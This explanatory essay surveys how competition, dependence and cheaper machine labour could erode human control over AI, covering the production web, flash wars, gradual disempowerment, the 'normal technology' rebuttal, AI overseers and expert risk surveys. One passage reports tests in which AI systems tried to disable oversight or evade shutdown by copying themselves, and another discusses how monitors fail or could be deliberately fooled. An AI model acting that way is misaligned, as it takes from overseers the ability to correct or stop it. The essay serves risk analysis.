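The first possibility is that competition never pauses. A firm that restores its human check after an accident is still at a disadvantage against rivals, which may not restore theirs. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four possible endings to a race to build AI more capable than people: someone stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the sides destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach the goal at about the same time. In the last case, nobody wins and the competition continues between the AI systems.

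How soon this would push people out depends on how large an advantage the machines have. Suppose firms without human checks hold a tenth of a market and grow by 5 percent a year, while firms with checks grow by 2 percent. The firms without checks would reach half the market in about 76 years. If they grew by 20 percent a year instead, they would reach it in less than 14. A small advantage would therefore leave people decades to change the rules. None of this requires misaligned AI, since every system may be doing what its owner asked.

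Dependence could also make a shutdown too harmful to carry out. For example, a food distributor with 100 human dispatchers might hand its delivery planning to AI agents and stop replacing dispatchers who leave, so that its staff shrinks by a fifth each year. If it needs 40 dispatchers to run deliveries by hand, it could safely switch the agents off at any time in the first four years. After five years it would have 33 dispatchers, and a shutdown would leave shops empty, even though no manager had decided to give up the ability to switch the agents off.

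The distributor could hire and train new dispatchers, but that might take a year. The condition for intervening in time would then be harder to meet, because a decision would need a year to take effect instead of minutes. This route doesn't require misaligned AI either. The better the agents work, the sooner a firm will let its manual skills go. Ukrainian power companies could restore electricity in 2015 because their workers still knew how to operate the grid by hand.

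Keep The Future Human predicts that people will eventually be no more able to turn off the AI systems running society than they are to turn off the internet or the oil companies. That comparison leaves some hope, because a government can order an internet shutdown if it fears something worse than the great damage the shutdown will do. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access for about five days in 2011.

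Failures can also spread between sectors. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, could worsen one another until they add up to a catastrophe. Bales assumes that nobody dominates the world, that people can follow events, if only with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. His scenario therefore doesn't require machine speed or an AI that seizes power. He claims only that it is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out ways AI might reduce the same harms.

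A link between two sectors can turn a short failure into a long one. Suppose engineers can restart a power grid in 12 hours if they can phone each other, but the phone masts' batteries last only eight hours. If the restart takes three days without phones, the link has made the outage six times as long. But the outage still ends. After the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed within seconds in April 2025, most people had electricity again by the next morning. A linked failure would last only if it destroyed something people need for recovery or did irreversible harm itself, as a nuclear war would.

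The fourth possibility, that AI systems resist being stopped, is the only one that mainly depends on misaligned AI. Keep The Future Human points to tests in which AI systems tried to disable oversight or avoid shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere. OpenAI could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on its computers. An agent trying to survive such a shutdown would have to find other computers, pay for them and stay hidden.

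Owners may also make their own systems hard to stop. An enemy who can fake a radio order to land can bring down any drone that obeys one, so a designer may build drones that do not accept the order. Their own commander then cannot order them to land either, even though the drones are not misaligned.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch combined competition and dependence in a story he called the "production web". In the story, software first advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, increasingly trade with one another. They find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records that might have shown what the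 companies were doing.

Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's survival, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, countries with strict rules loosen them or lose influence to countries with lax ones. The ending stays the same, because competitive pressure leads to it whichever company or profession goes first. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one company would therefore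 not be enough to stop the process, and he thinks such a process can arise at any speed.

The story is less convincing about why companies would harm the people who own them. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters tuned for productive business, which sounds like ordinary misaligned AI. When readers raised this, he replied that an automated chief executive might follow its board's wishes closely at first. But regular board meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the system to act without meeting first. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none could get the others to agree.

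A faster system makes more decisions between board meetings, so at least one is more likely to depart seriously from what the board wants. If one decision in 10,000 does so, a system that makes 100 decisions between meetings has a 1 percent chance of at least one such departure. With 10,000 decisions, the chance is 63 percent. The board can still correct the departures it finds, unless competition has made correction too expensive.

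In a faster version, which Critch calls a "flash economy", bargaining agents appear online in the first month and have deals with almost every major company by day 150. In the second year they build factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so one would become about 1.7 million in eight days if materials never ran out. Concrete alone, however, normally takes about four weeks to reach its design strength. Software can speed up negotiation far more easily than construction, and Critch takes no position on how fast the story could unfold in reality.

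He also describes a war between two countries that respond to any apparent attack with total annihilation, triggered by a faulty sensor. In one variant people are in the loop, but they have public orders to retaliate, and everyone still dies. The outcome is permanent even though no AI system rules anyone. The policy of all-out retaliation contributes at least as much to this outcome as speed does.

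### Competitive pressure and gradual disempowerment

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar argument about competitive pressure on armies and companies. In their military scenario, officers consult AI systems, find the advice reliably better than their own judgment, and give the systems more authority. New weapons then leave less time to respond, so both sides automate their retaliation, and a malfunction starts a flash war.

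They argue that leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If automation removed the risk of defeat, this would be a reasonable trade for a leader who considered defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. But if keeping people in charge raised the chance of defeat by only 5 percentage points, defeat would have to be at least twice as bad as extinction for the trade to be reasonable. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that they will almost certainly lose without automation, and a frightened government could wrongly believe this.

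*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a lasting loss of control that requires neither an accident nor an AI system that seeks power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken together. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens.

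Several of the pressures they describe have little to do with reaction time. A company can make as many copies of an AI worker as it can afford to run, and it owes them no minimum wage. Young people may not spend years learning a profession that they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer skilled people to take the work back if AI performs poorly. Companies that grow rich from automation can also spend money to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

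| Scenario | Where speed matters | Where being cheaper or better matters | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production web, slow versions | Deals and payments outrun banks and regulators | AI replaces managers, engineers and workers | At least some drift from owners' wishes |
| Flash economy | Nearly everywhere, including construction | Agents bargain better than people | Yes |
| Automated war | Retaliation and escalation | Officers come to rely on AI advice | No, a malfunction is enough |
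| Gradual disempowerment | People struggle to oversee so much fast work | AI replaces people throughout society | No |

In these scenarios, speed is the main reason a sudden accident happens, but people might be unable to recover their position mainly because machine work is cheaper and better.

### Losing influence while nobody wins

The rivals may remain evenly matched while people as a group lose influence. Suppose ten AI-run companies each hold about a tenth of an industry and keep overtaking one another. A competition authority looking for a monopoly would find nothing wrong, yet customers, employees and directors could all have less say than when the industry depended on them.

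Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but command a shrinking share of the economy. Workers in the United States have received around 60 percent of national income for more than a century. Suppose their income grows by 2 percent a year while the economy grows by 10 percent. After 20 years they earn nearly 50 percent more, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to about 13 percent. Most would probably feel better off during those years and so have little reason to demand a shutdown.

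In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. AI-run companies might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making goods for customers with little to spend. Governments could prevent both outcomes by taxing the companies and sharing out the money. Shareholders would also benefit as the companies grew. So the prediction depends on people losing political power and ownership as well as their jobs.

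A loss of human influence can last even if it stops well short of extinction. If voters can replace a government but every government has to follow the advice of systems that nobody understands, voting no longer decides much. But a slow decline leaves people many chances to change course through elections, budgets and investment decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to miss these chances because pressure in one part of society weakens the others, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

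### The case that people keep control

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower and more manageable future. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people adapted.

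"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that a better AI model does not change society until someone turns it into a product and organisations learn to use it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings, production lines and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it was too dangerous to let them learn from crashes.

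Physical production and law impose further delays. An AI system may design a drug in an afternoon, but testing it still takes as long as patients take to recover or fall ill. A company that orders a power station still needs land, permits and years of construction. These delays give people time to notice a dangerous development and object to it, however fast the software runs.

Owners and governments also have ways to stop AI systems without understanding their decisions. A bank can freeze an account, an electricity company can cut off a data centre, and a court can seize its equipment. An AI system generally cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name, so it has to act through a person or company that a court can hold responsible. Even a very capable system would need suppliers willing to keep serving it.

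Competition can also reward caution. Uber sold its self-driving division two years after one of its test vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg. General Motors stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxi business in 2024, the year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, stayed in business. A firm that drops its safety checks may lose its licence and its customers before it gains much from being faster.

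Other researchers doubt that this will protect people for long. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is sufficient if the AI is misaligned. The figures on working hours also predate the spread of AI agents. Electronic trading, which needs no new factories, replaced people much faster than electricity changed manufacturing. Legal barriers can fall too. Since 2021, Wyoming has let people register companies run by software, much like the online organisations in Critch's fast story.

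Owners' power to switch off their agents is also limited, because they can use it only if someone has paid to maintain an alternative. A government can order every company in its country to disconnect its agents at once, so that none loses business to a domestic rival, but a food distributor without human dispatchers will still be unable to deliver.

Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to the flash economy but a much weaker one to gradual disempowerment, which can take decades. Over that time, Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, while Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that pay for close oversight to lose to firms that don't. Liability, licensing and customers' preferences could make oversight profitable in some industries but not others.

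In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making society more resilient instead of restricting what AI companies may release, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. A distributor that keeps paying 40 dispatchers it rarely needs is investing in this kind of resilience, but their salaries are easy to cut from a budget.

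### AI systems that watch other AI systems

If people are too slow to supervise AI agents, other AI systems could do it instead. An AI overseer could check every payment or order in milliseconds and block the dangerous ones, while people set its rules and inspect its work later. Banks already use software that can block a suspicious card payment before any employee sees it. A firm also has less reason to remove an AI overseer that adds a second to each job than a human reviewer who adds ten minutes.

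Control then depends on how reliable the overseer is and whether it fails when the agent does. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one action in 100, and an overseer misses a tenth of these mistakes. If their errors are independent, one action in 1,000 goes wrong, and a second overseer reduces this to one in 10,000. But if half the agent's mistakes come from a flaw that every overseer shares, adding the second overseer only reduces the rate from about one in 180 to one in 198.

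Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that people may miss a shared failure because it looks like agreement. Every system confidently reaches the same wrong conclusion, and none raises an alarm. Using AI overseers from different developers should help, though they may have learned from much the same data.

A misaligned overseer would be worse than a careless one, because it might let dangerous actions through on purpose. People can test overseers by planting errors, as they can with human reviewers, and software makes this much cheaper. If an overseer catches all of 3,000 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors like these is probably below 0.1 percent. The test is less informative if the overseer can recognise it. Chin and colleagues mention that Meta's safety policy already lists awareness of evaluations and monitors among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

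People also have to inspect the overseer often enough. If they inspect it every Monday and a failure leads to irreversible harm within a day, they will catch only about one failure in seven in time. Daily inspections would catch most of them, if each inspection is quick and the inspectors understand what they see. Otherwise the inspectors have the same problem as the officer who approves 600 targets a day.

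Rivalry limits what even a reliable overseer can do, because each side's overseer enforces only that side's orders. An overseer could help prevent a flash war by recognising a false alarm and holding fire, but its commander might consider this a weakness. To rule out a flash war, the two sides would have to share an overseer or at least agree on what makes their overseers stop. They would then face the same difficulty as governments that want to verify each other's software.

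### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a collective expert estimate. It surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers.

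On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if organisations took no additional measures against AI risks, and at 7 percent if they took practical, affordable ones. For misaligned AI, the estimates were about 17 and 9 percent. The experts considered competition about as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe, and they expected the measures to reduce the risk from competition by more than half. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

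These numbers do not measure the chance of lasting exclusion. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and the world could recover from that. "Competitive dynamics" meant companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they were rushing to develop and use AI. A separate category, for risks from several interacting AI systems, is closer to machine-speed competition. The experts gave every category at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even with precautions.

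The experts were also not trained forecasters. They rated only risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. An earlier forecasting tournament that they cite asked about human extinction, which would certainly be permanent. Participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent, an estimate that excludes futures in which people survive but no longer make the decisions.
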